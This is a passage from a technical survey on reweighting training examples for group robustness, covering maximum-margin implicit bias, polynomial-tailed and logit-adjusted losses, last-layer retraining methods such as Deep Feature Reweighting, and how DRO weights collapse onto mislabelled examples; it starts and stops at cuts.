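$$\frac{\ln n+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)+M}{\gamma^*\ln t}.$$

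Here $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin and $p^*$ gives each example's share in the maximum-margin solution, which is zero for examples that aren't support vectors. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights $q$ are from $p^*$.

The bound is smaller when the weight is on examples near the boundary, and such weights sped up training in Xu and colleagues' simulations. This gives some support to upweighting hard examples, but only as a way of reaching the same classifier sooner. If the maximum-margin classifier relies on the background to recognise birds, a model trained with these weights will still come to rely on it.

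Training can also approach the limit faster if the steps get larger as the gradients vanish. For a linear model with exponential loss, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this improves the rate from $1/\ln t$ to $\ln t/\sqrt t$. They also find that training does not converge to the maximum-margin classifier for losses that fall off more slowly, which is why some remedies change the loss.

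*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that the maximum-margin classifier's large margin comes with a guarantee of good performance on new data. But the guarantee concerns average error on data like the training set, so the classifier can still fail on a small group.

### Changing weights and wide networks

Group DRO and similar methods change the weights during training, so results about fixed weights don't cover them. Zhai and colleagues extend the theory to any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the losses. For squared loss, the proof above already allows the weights to change, as long as the training loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues show that the loss does go to zero if the inputs are linearly independent, the learning rate is small enough, and each weight converges to a positive number. With logistic loss, a linear model converges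 to the maximum-margin classifier under the same conditions.

Their result for neural networks uses a linear approximation. If the parameters stay close to their starting values $\theta^{(0)}$, the network's output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta^{(0)})+\left\langle\theta-\theta^{(0)},\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta^{(0)})\right\rangle.$$

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output at the start of training, so the span argument applies with these gradients in place of the inputs. In a very wide network, each parameter has to move only slightly to fit the data, so the approximation stays accurate. Zhai and colleagues had to prove that it stays accurate throughout training even when the example weights change. They found a mistake in an earlier proof for equal example weights and fixed it by starting the final layer's parameters at zero.

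The theorem applies to two such networks that start from the same parameters, one trained with changing example weights and the other on average loss. Their predictions on any new input end up differing by at most a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width. Halving this bound requires a network 16 times as wide.

The theorem for wide networks requires squared loss. With logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, so they move far from their starting values and the linear approximation fails. There is therefore no such result for the most common set-up in the experiments, a network trained on cross-entropy without regularisation.

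Zhai and colleagues also tested a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With squared loss, average-loss training, fixed group weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. With logistic loss, the directions of the reweighted models still differed from that of average-loss training by about 0.06 after 10 million epochs, an angle of three to four degrees. Training had stopped by then because the loss was too small to distinguish numerically from zero.

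### How much regularisation it takes

Zhai and colleagues also examined how strong L2 regularisation must be for the weights to affect the final model. They proved that a penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2$ makes little difference unless it raises the training loss.

For linear models this follows from the earlier proof. The penalty pulls the parameters back towards their starting point, so the change in the parameters still lies in the span of the inputs. If the average training loss ends at $\varepsilon$, the squared errors sum to $2n\varepsilon$, and the inequality used before gives

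$$\|\theta-\theta^*\|\le\frac{\sqrt{2n\varepsilon}}{s}.$$

A model with low training loss must therefore be close to $\theta^*$, the interpolating model that average-loss training would find without a penalty. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar bound for wide networks, where predictions differ by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ plus a term that vanishes as the width grows.

In the example with two inputs, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with a penalty of $\mu=0.001$ give $(0.996,-0.993,0.003)$, very close to the solution without a penalty. The average training loss is 0.000025. Raising the penalty to $\mu=0.1$ makes the weights matter. The result is then $(0.75,-0.58,0.17)$, compared with $(0.83,-0.83,0)$ for equal weights, and the average training loss rises to 0.087, mostly from the example with the small weight.

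The theorem fits the experiments in which Group DRO needed a strong penalty, but it guarantees similar predictions only when the training loss is very low. If the inputs have a length of at most 1, $s$ is also at most 1. In that case, for a linear model with 4,795 training examples (the size of the Waterbirds training set), the bound guarantees that predictions differ by less than 0.1 only if the average training loss is below about one in a million. A model can classify every training example correctly with a much higher loss than that, so a penalty might keep the weights relevant without lowering training accuracy.

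For logistic loss, the guarantee is weaker still. A regularised wide network with a training loss below $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed to agree with the maximum-margin version of its linear approximation wherever that version's output is larger in size than $C/\sqrt{-\ln(2\varepsilon)}$, for some constant $C$. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers this threshold only from $0.51C$ to $0.28C$. The guarantee therefore still allows plenty of disagreement near the boundary, where images from a small group may well lie.

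### Training long enough, and with which optimiser

All the results without a penalty describe training that continues until the loss goes to zero. With early stopping, the weights can still have a large effect, as they did in the first rows of both tables. The theorems do not show whether this effect is useful or when to stop training. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on test error that applies at any stage of training, and they argue that good weights can lower this bound by increasing the margin sooner. But an upper bound can't show that a particular weighting reduces errors on a small group.

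Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easier tasks. They doubt it is a general solution, because two large comparisons on realistic data found that methods of this kind mostly failed to beat average-loss training even with early stopping.

The example weights still affect the final model when it cannot fit all the training data. If two identical images have opposite labels, for instance, any model has to compromise between them, and the weights determine how. Xu and colleagues show that when a linear classifier can separate only part of the data, the inseparable part contributes a finite, weight-dependent term to the solution. Large networks can usually fit all their training data, so this matters mainly for small models.

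The span argument also depends on the optimiser. It covers gradient descent on random batches, because each step adds multiples of the inputs. It doesn't cover Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately. Adam's first step moves every parameter by nearly the same amount, up or down. In the two-input example, a first step of size 0.3 leads to $(0.3,-0.3,0.3)$ if the first example has more weight and $(0.3,-0.3,-0.3)$ if the second does. Neither point lies in the span of the inputs. Switching to ordinary gradient descent after this step leads to $(0.9,-1.1,0.1)$ in the first case and $(1.1,-0.9,-0.1)$ in the second. Both models fit the data perfectly, so further training won't remove the difference caused by the weights.

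Soudry and colleagues note that Adam doesn't generally lead to the same maximum-margin classifier as gradient descent. This may not matter much in practice, since Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights also faded when they trained with Adam.

### Weights that vanish

Zhai and colleagues' convergence results require every weight to converge to a positive value. For logistic loss, part of the theory requires only that each weight eventually stays above some positive number, provided that the loss goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges. Neither requirement on the weights is met if the weight stays concentrated on some examples, because the weights of the neglected examples go to zero.

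Weights can be very uneven at every step and still have no effect on the final model. Suppose that in the two-input example all the weight goes to whichever example has the higher loss, starting with the first. The effective sample size is then always 1. With $h=0.5$, each step fits one example exactly, and the parameters go from $(0.5,0,0.5)$ to $(0.5,-0.75,-0.25)$ to $(0.875,-0.75,0.125)$. The remaining error halves with every step, and the model converges to $(1,-1,0)$ as before. The convergence theorem does not apply here because the weights never converge, but the span proof still applies because the loss goes to zero.

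The result is different if all the weight stays on one example. If the second example has all the weight from the start, training ends at $(0,-0.5,-0.5)$ and never fits the first example, as if it had been removed. The damage is much smaller here if the weight moves to the second example only after ten steps with equal weights. The final model then predicts 0.92 for the first example, close to its target of 1.

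A weight can also shrink gradually. If the inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, each step multiplies the error on example $i$ by $1-hq_i^{(t)}$, where $h$ is the learning rate. When $h$ is small, this error goes to zero only if the example's weights over all steps add up to infinity. Weights that fall as $1/\sqrt t$ meet this condition. If the weight instead starts at 0.5 and halves at every step, the sum is only 1, and with $h=0.5$ training never removes about 58% of the original error.

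Logistic loss is more sensitive, because a weight of $1/\sqrt t$ has the same effect as raising $m_i$ by $\frac12\ln t$, which grows as fast as $m_i$ itself. In the example on a line, if the negative example's weight falls as $1/\sqrt t$ while the positive example's stays fixed, the boundary settles at −1/3 instead of the midpoint.

Not all common methods meet these conditions. CVaR with $\alpha<1$ gives some examples zero weight at every step, so at least one example must repeatedly get zero weight. The squared-loss proof still applies if CVaR drives every loss to zero, but the logistic-loss theorems do not apply. In Group DRO, the weights depend on the groups' accumulated losses. If the losses shrink by a constant factor at each step, as they can with squared loss, their sums are finite and the weights settle at positive values. Logistic losses shrink roughly as $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$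 grows without limit, so a group's weight could drift towards zero. This might not change the final model, since the group losing weight would be the one with examples furthest from the boundary. In Zhai and colleagues' six-image test, the group weights settled.

The theorems therefore can't show that concentrated weights are harmless. An example whose loss stays high can keep gaining weight, and the examples left with little weight may then remain unfitted.

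### Networks that learn features

The theorem for wide networks treats the features as fixed, because the parameters barely move. Practical networks change their features during training, and the weights might influence which features they learn. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such networks.

Xu and colleagues have a result for some networks that do learn features, namely those in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. This rules out the usual bias terms. They add a penalty on the size of the parameters and consider the model that minimises the penalised loss. As the penalty shrinks to zero, this model's margin, measured after rescaling the parameters to length 1, approaches the largest possible value whatever weights the examples have. But training might not find that model, and in a non-linear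 network two models with the same margin can make different predictions on new images. The result therefore doesn't show that the weights have no effect.

*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to describing the final model. It studies how to choose treatments for patients, weighting each patient's loss by how well the treatment turned out. Wang adapts existing theory for networks with one hidden layer, in which the hidden neurons also learn. As the width and training time go to infinity, the network approaches a function that separates the data with the smallest possible variation norm. This norm measures the total output weight the function needs when built from neurons of a standard size, and it does not include the patients' loss weights.

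This result assumes, but does not prove, that the network's predictions converge, apart from their overall scale. If several functions share the smallest norm, the weights could still affect which one training finds. In one simulation, Wang used each observation only once to reduce overfitting, so training stopped long before this limit could apply.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe two general problems with using the maximum margin to explain the experiments. First, researchers know exactly which classifier gradient descent approaches only in limited settings, and they have not proved that it reaches the maximum-margin classifier even for two-layer linear networks. Second, training approaches the maximum margin extremely slowly, even in linear models. For ordinary networks trained on cross-entropy, the best evidence that the weights lose their influence is still experimental.

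## Losses and retraining methods that keep the weights effective

Under cross-entropy, the effect of the weights fades because a weight shifts an example's score $m_i$ by only a fixed amount, while the scores keep growing. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the exponential tail of the loss rather than to overparameterisation. They argue that with a loss that falls off more slowly, a model can fit every training example and still depend on the weights.

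### A loss with a slower tail

Their polynomial-tailed loss uses a logistic curve for small scores and a power of $m$ for large ones. The version in their experiments is

$$\ell(m)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\ln(1+e^{-m})}{\ln(1+e^{-1})} & \text{if } m<1,\\[2ex] m^{-a} & \text{if } m\ge 1,\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is a positive number. Multiplying the tail by a weight gives

$$q_i\,m_i^{-a}=\left(\frac{m_i}{q_i^{1/a}}\right)^{-a}.$$

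The weight therefore has the same effect as dividing the score by a constant. Unlike adding a constant, this has the same proportional effect at a score of 500 as at 5.

For linear models on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the direction

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q_i}{m_i^{a}}\quad\text{subject to } m_i>0\ \text{ for all } i.$$

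Because $\theta$ has length 1 here, $m_i$ is the example's margin, its distance from the boundary. Examples with larger weights tend to get larger margins. The starting point and the shape of the loss at small scores do not affect the limit.

Take two perpendicular examples, $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(0,1)$ with label −1, and let $a=1$. The classifier is then $(m_1,-m_2)$ with $m_1^2+m_2^2=1$. Minimising $q_1/m_1+q_2/m_2$ under this constraint gives $q_1/m_1^3=q_2/m_2^3$, so

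$$\frac{m_1}{m_2}=\left(\frac{q_1}{q_2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

A weight ratio of 8 gives a margin ratio of 2. With cross-entropy, the margin ratio approaches 1, but slowly. With the loss $e^{-m}$, tiny steps and a start from zero, it is 1.44 after a training time of 1,000 and 1.18 after a million. For other exponents $a$, the margin ratio is the weight ratio raised to the power $1/(a+2)$ instead of its cube root, so a steeper tail weakens the effect of the weights. With $a=2$, a weight ratio of 8 gives a margin ratio of 1.68.

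### Cubing the weights

If one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other and the test set is balanced, the usual choice is to give each rare example $\tau$ times the weight of a common one. Wang and colleagues prove that a much larger weight works with their loss in a particular setting. Each class forms a cluster, the two cluster centres are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$, and the number of dimensions $d$ is far larger than the number of examples $n$. With $a=1$ and a weight ratio between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$, the test error is, with high probability, at most

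$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n\,\|\mu\|^4}{\tau d}\right)$$

for some constant $c$.

The cube is related to the cube root in the two-example case. With so many dimensions, the training examples are almost perpendicular to each other, so a weight ratio of $w$ makes the rare examples' margins about $w^{1/3}$ times as large as the common examples' margins. An example's contribution to the classifier is roughly proportional to its margin. The common class has $\tau$ times as many examples, so the two classes contribute equally when $w^{1/3}=\tau$, or $w=\tau^3$. For a 10:1 imbalance, that means a weight ratio of 1,000.

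In the same setting with Gaussian noise, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 once $\tau$ exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{n}\,\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt{d}$. This bound does not apply to mild imbalances. The maximum-margin classifier gives the rare examples no extra margin, so the common class dominates. Wang and colleagues give a case that satisfies the conditions of both theorems. In that case, the error with cubed weights goes to zero as $d$ grows, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at or above 1/8.

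### Tests on networks that interpolate

They then trained networks without regularisation, using $a=1$, and continued after training accuracy reached 100%. One dataset contained CIFAR-10 cats and dogs in a ratio of 10:1. The other was a 2% sample of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group. The table shows accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of images from each class or group, averaged over ten runs. For the last column, they raised the standard weights to the power 1.5 on the cats and dogs and 2 on CelebA, the largest powers that kept training stable.

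| Dataset | Loss | Equal weights | Standard weights | Weights raised to a power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Cats and dogs | Polynomial tail | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |
| CelebA sample | Cross-entropy | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| CelebA sample | Polynomial tail | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% |

The weights clearly helped with the polynomial-tailed loss but not with cross-entropy. Without weights, the polynomial-tailed loss did worse than cross-entropy, so adding them left it only about three points ahead of plain cross-entropy on each dataset. On CelebA, cross-entropy with standard weights and early stopping did at least as well, reaching 84.9%.

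Tuning $a$ and the power of the weights raised accuracy on the cats and dogs to 67.3%. On CelebA, the polynomial loss gave a worst-group accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 43.1% for cross-entropy. With Group DRO, the two losses gave 66.5% and 60.4%. Discarding images until the groups were the same size gave 72.1%, although this varied a lot between runs (a standard error of 8.6 points). The polynomial tail keeps the weights effective, but on CelebA it protected the smallest group less well than discarding images did.

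The method fits the model without held-out data, but the weights come from known classes or groups. Wang and colleagues also used a validation set to choose the exponents.

### Logit adjustment

Another approach keeps cross-entropy and changes the scores inside it, which are also called logits. Let $\pi_y$ be the share of training examples with label $y$. By Bayes' rule, moving from the training data to a balanced test set divides the probability of each class by $\pi_y$, before rescaling. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the equivalent correction to the scores:

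$$z_y^{\text{balanced}}=z_y-\ln\pi_y.$$

For example, suppose one of two classes makes up 10% of the training data, and a model gives it a probability of 0.3 and the other class 0.7. Dividing each probability by its class's share of the training data gives 3 and 0.78. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the rare class an adjusted probability of 0.79.

The correction can also go into the training loss, by adding $\ln\pi_y$ to each score before computing cross-entropy. Logit adjustment needs only the class frequencies. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) notes that it is Fisher consistent for the average of the per-class error rates, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it leads to the classifier with the lowest such average.

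That guarantee does not cover a model that interpolates a limited dataset. With two classes, an additive shift $\iota$ turns the loss into $\ln(1+e^{\iota-m})$. When $m$ is large, this is close to $e^{\iota}e^{-m}$, equivalent to weighting the example by $e^{\iota}$, so the shift's effect fades as a weight's does.

### Scaling the scores

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine weights, additive shifts and multiplicative factors in the vector-scaling loss. For two classes it is

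$$w\,\ln\left(1+e^{\iota-\Delta m}\right),$$

where the weight $w$, the shift $\iota$ and the factor $\Delta$ depend on the example's class or group.

When scores are large, the loss is close to $w\,e^{\iota}e^{-\Delta m}$. An example with $\Delta=0.5$ then needs about twice the score of an example with $\Delta=1$ to reach the same loss. Kini and colleagues prove this for linear models on separable data. They minimise the loss while limiting the length of $\theta$, and show that as the limit grows, the direction of $\theta$ converges to the solution of

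$$\min_\theta\|\theta\|\quad\text{subject to } m_i\ge\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The weights $w$ and shifts $\iota$ do not appear in this problem. For the two perpendicular examples, factors of 0.5 and 1 therefore give a margin ratio of 2 for any $w$ and $\iota$.

The small multiplicative factor that eventually gives a rare class a wide margin reduces that class's influence early in training, because an example's gradient is proportional to $\Delta$ when all the scores are zero. An additive shift can compensate for this. On an imbalanced CIFAR-10, a network trained with multiplicative factors alone had reached about 93% training accuracy by epoch 200, compared with about 97% for one that also used additive shifts. After 300 epochs, the two had almost the same balanced test accuracy, as the theory predicts.

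At ordinary training lengths, the choice between shifts and factors seems less important than the theory suggests. In one imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Balanced accuracy was 71.9% with plain cross-entropy, 72.6% with class weights and 80.8% with either logit adjustment or vector scaling. In a version where half the classes were rare, vector scaling reached 79.1% and logit adjustment 78.2%. Kini and colleagues tuned these methods on the test images, so the figures for the adjusted losses may be slightly too high.

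Additive shifts did better than expected even on interpolating networks. In the cats-and-dogs experiments, Wang and colleagues got 66.9% with logit adjustment, close to the tuned polynomial loss, and 69.3% with vector scaling. The best shift was three times the usual size, equivalent to a weight ratio of 1,000, so 400 epochs may have been too few for its effect to fade. Vector scaling was sensitive to its settings, and reached only 58.6% when Wang and colleagues searched around the range that Kini and colleagues had recommended.

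On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set each group's factor to the ratio of its size to the largest group's, raised to the power 0.3. This gives waterbirds on land a factor of 0.29, so their target margin is about 3.5 times that of landbirds on land. After 300 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with cross-entropy, 70.1% with additive shifts alone, 75.4% with multiplicative factors alone and 76.7% with both. Group DRO with cross-entropy reached 75.2%, and adding multiplicative factors raised that to 79.9%. All these results are well below the roughly 90% that Group DRO reaches with strong regularisation.

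### How large the factors should be

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyse a linear model with real and shortcut features. They split the data into examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and examples where it does not. With suitable additive shifts and a factor for each group within a factor of two of its share of the data, the worst-group error is at most

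$$Q\left(\frac{c\,R}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the upper tail of the normal distribution, $c$ is a constant and $R$ measures the combined strength of the real and shortcut features. The bound holds for any imbalance, but only if the real features are at least as strong as the shortcut and $d$ is larger than roughly $n^2$. They also prove that additive shifts alone can leave a substantial error when the groups are imbalanced and the shortcut is strong.

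Factors proportional to group size make the smaller group's margin larger than the larger group's by the full imbalance ratio, as cubed weights do with the polynomial loss. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) recommend a milder adjustment in *Importance Tempering*. Their method also multiplies the scores by a factor for each group. They extend the margin result to some non-linear networks, though only to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum. Their upper bound on error is smallest when the factors are proportional to the square root of class size, which for a 100:1 imbalance gives a margin ratio of 10 instead of 100.

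In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 imbalance, square-root factors raised worst-group accuracy from 21.5% to 57.2% and average accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7%. The theory does not settle how large the factors should be (powers of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 are all in use), so users have to tune them. When the groups differ from the classes, these methods also need a group label for every training example.

### Retraining only the last layer

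The methods so far change how the whole network trains. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrain only the last layer. An image classification network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them linearly into class scores. Even when the last layer relies on a shortcut, the features may still contain the information needed for the task.

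To test this, they trained networks on Waterbirds and then evaluated them on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the normal test images to 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even when the background had matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned much about birds before they were trained on Waterbirds.

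A harder test used networks without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed an object that was harder to classify. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier fitted to the networks' features identified the harder object almost as well as possible. When the shortcut matched the label in every training image, the classifier still did well if the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck.

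Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the average loss and freeze everything except its last layer.
2. Take held-out data with group labels, and discard examples until every group is as small as the smallest.
3. Fit a new last layer to the remaining data, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero.

The method repeats the last two steps on ten random balanced subsets and averages the resulting layers. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above Group DRO.

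The retraining data has to be held out because the network has already fitted its training examples, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing them gave clearly worse results. Part of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from better data, since the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56.

### How many examples the last layer needs

A last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often cannot fit all the held-out data, and the example weights then matter again. However, it may still be able to fit a small dataset. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, while the balanced Waterbirds subset has only 532 images, so the method also relies on its penalty and on discarding data.

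*Thumb on the Scale* works out the best class weights for intermediate cases, with fewer features than examples. It assumes squared loss and two classes with equal, spherical Gaussian noise. Let $n_{\text{rare}}$ and $n_{\text{common}}$ be the class sizes and $d$ the number of features. The weight ratio that equalises the two classes' errors simplifies to

$$\frac{n_{\text{common}}-d/2}{n_{\text{rare}}-d/2}.$$

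In effect, each class has $d/2$ fewer examples, where $d$ is the number of features. The usual weight, the ratio of class sizes, is therefore right only when $d$ is very small compared with the number of examples in each class. If the rare class has fewer than $d/2$ examples, no weight can equalise the errors.

With 800 common examples, 200 rare ones and 200 features, the formula gives a ratio of 7 instead of the usual 4. When each class centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the equations in the paper give these errors on the worse class:

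| Method | Error on the worse class |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.36% |
| Weight ratio of 4 | 5.65% |
| Weight ratio of 7 | 5.51% |
| Discarding 600 common examples | 9.12% |

Weighting the examples produces most of the gain here, and correcting for the number of features adds very little. Discarding data does almost as badly as weighting all examples equally, which is the opposite of what happens in networks that interpolate.

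The correction is larger when data is scarce. One test used images of trucks and aeroplanes, with aeroplanes making up 9% of the data. With 20 examples and two features, the formula gives a ratio of 21.5, compared with about 10 from the class sizes, and the larger weight gave more balanced results. However, two was the number of directions that captured 99% of the variation, not the actual number of features, and the theory does not justify this rule of thumb. The results were also noisy because such a small sample contains only one or two aeroplanes.

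### Choosing the weights without group labels

Deep Feature Reweighting needs group labels on the data it uses for retraining. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace these labels with the first model's confidence. They train a network on 80% of the training data until it converges, then retrain the last layer on the other 20% with weights

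$$q_i\propto\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma p_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label, $n_{y_i}$ is the size of the example's class, and $\gamma$ controls how much extra weight hard examples get. A penalty also keeps the new layer close to the old one.

Unlike Just Train Twice, Automatic Feature Reweighting does not need to stop training its first model early, because the model was not trained on the 20% and still makes mistakes on it. Since $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the largest weight within a class is at most $e^\gamma$ times the smallest, or about 81 times with $\gamma=4.4$, though a mislabelled example can still get the largest weight. On Waterbirds, $\gamma=4.4$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight.

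The weights were less balanced on CelebA. Blond women are also harder than average for the first model, and they outnumber blond men by about 14 to 1, so raising $\gamma$ gave blond women much of the weight. Worst-group accuracy was 82.0%, compared with about 86% when Qiu and colleagues balanced the weights using true group labels. They also trained a neural network to find balanced weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it failed. This suggests that any method limited to the same information, including Just Train Twice, would have the same problem on this dataset.

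The method still uses group labels to choose its settings, though it may need very few. On Waterbirds, five labelled validation examples were enough for nearly the full improvement, while Deep Feature Reweighting overfitted them and did worse than average-loss training. Retraining only the last layer adds about 6% to the training time on average, compared with 205% for Just Train Twice.

### Weighting examples by their effect on a group

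High loss is only a rough guide to whether an example will help a neglected group. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, estimate its effect directly. They hold out part of the training data, for example 10%, train a network on the rest and freeze its features. Half of the group-labelled validation set becomes a target set. The method then repeats the following steps:

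1. Fit the last layer to the held-out data, using the current example weights.
2. Measure the loss of each group in the target set, and shift attention towards the groups with high loss, as in Group DRO.
3. Estimate how increasing each held-out example's weight would change those losses.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would lower the losses, and reduce the others.

The estimate in step 3 is an influence function,

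$$-\nabla L_g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

where $L_g$ is the target loss of group $g$, $\ell_i$ is the loss of held-out example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Both gradients are with respect to the last layer's parameters. If the value is negative, more weight on example $i$ would lower the group's loss. With an L2 penalty, the last layer has a single best solution, so the formula gives the exact rate of change there. Leaving out $H$ lowered worst-group accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 5.4 points on Waterbirds.

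This approach also handles wrong labels better. Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the held-out data and found only a slight drop in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The method gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights near zero, whereas a rule based on loss would have given them large weights. However, the target set had correct labels, so the test does not show how well the method works when those labels are wrong too.

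The table compares worst-group accuracy for the retraining methods. The figures for average-loss training are from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | Choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% |
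| Deep Feature Reweighting | Fitting the last layer and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group-robust Sample Reweighting | Choosing weights and settings | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Group DRO | Training the whole network and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Some of these gains look too large because the baseline, average-loss training, does much better on CelebA with wider tuning. Class reweighting, as tuned by Idrissi and colleagues, also did about as well on CelebA as Automatic Feature Reweighting. Deep Feature Reweighting and Group-robust Sample Reweighting still do several points better, and they need group labels only on the validation set.

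### When the features are not good enough

Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the features lack. Kirichenko and colleagues saw this limit when they tried to make an ImageNet model classify objects by shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflict, the original model classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

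Sometimes the information is present earlier in the network but does not reach the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore selects features from every layer and fits the new classifier to those. It reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. However, using more features gives the classifier more parameters per held-out example, which makes it easier for the classifier to fit all the data and for the weights to lose their effect again.

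## How the weights collapse onto a few examples or one group

Even when the weights affect the trained model, they help only if they fall on useful examples. Rules that weight examples by their loss often put nearly all the weight on a few examples or one group, and those may be mislabelled or impossible to learn.

### Why the worst case lies at a corner

If the weights in distributionally robust optimisation only have to be non-negative and sum to one, then

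$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i\ \le\ \ell_{\max}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i=\ell_{\max}.$$

The weighted average loss equals the highest loss only when all the weight is on examples with that highest loss. If one example has a higher loss than every other, the worst-case weighting puts all the weight on it, however small the gap.

With three examples, the allowed weights form a triangle, and at each corner one example has all the weight. The weighted loss is linear in the weights, so it rises at a constant rate as weight moves from a lower-loss example to a higher-loss one, and its maximum is at a corner. If the losses are 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the third example gets all the weight. If the first loss then rises to 1.02, all the weight moves to the first example.

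The same argument applies to groups, with each group's average loss in place of an example's loss. CVaR caps each weight, which cuts the corners off the triangle, but the maximum is still at a corner of the smaller region, where the worst $\alpha n$ examples share the weight equally. Chi-square DRO restricts the weights to a region with a curved boundary, so they change gradually with the losses, as they do under a KL penalty.

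The losses are fixed in the corner argument, but giving an example more weight normally lowers its loss. Suppose again that a model can only output a constant $c$, and two examples have targets 1 and −1. If the first has all the weight, $c$ moves towards 1 and the second example's loss becomes higher than the first's. The worst-case loss is lowest at $c=0$, where both squared losses are 1, and the model stays there only if the weights are equal.

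All the weight can stay on one example or group only if its loss remains the highest after the network trains on it alone. A large network can fit any single example, so the weight normally shifts to other examples. A group with many wrong labels can keep the weight if something, such as regularisation, stops the network from memorising those labels.

### The cycle in a large network

Suppose we use CVaR to train a network on the highest-loss tenth of a dataset with ten classes, in which a tenth of the labels are wrong. At the start all the losses are similar, so about a tenth of the selected examples are mislabelled. As the network learns the classes, the loss falls on correct labels and rises on wrong ones. Once the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95, a correct label has a loss of 0.05 and a wrong one has a loss of at least 3.0. The highest-loss tenth then consists almost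 entirely of mislabelled examples, and the correctly labelled ones get almost no weight.

Training on only the worst examples in each batch also makes the gradients noisier, because each average covers fewer examples. In a batch of 400 images, the worst tenth is 40 images, so the standard error of the average gradient is about 3.2 times as large as for the full batch, if individual gradients vary as much in both. Wrong labels have little in common, so fitting one does little to help the model fit another.

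A large network can still memorise mislabelled examples, but its parameters have to move far from their starting values, according to earlier work cited in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). These changes may well raise the loss on correctly labelled examples that currently have no weight. Once the loss on those examples exceeds the loss on the memorised ones, the weight shifts to them and the cycle can repeat.

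Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, provide evidence for the first half of this cycle. At each step they drew a large random batch and trained only on the tenth with the highest loss or the largest gradient. When they repeated some of the tests with 10% of the labels randomly changed, high-loss selection picked far more mislabelled images than random selection did. The table gives final test accuracy.

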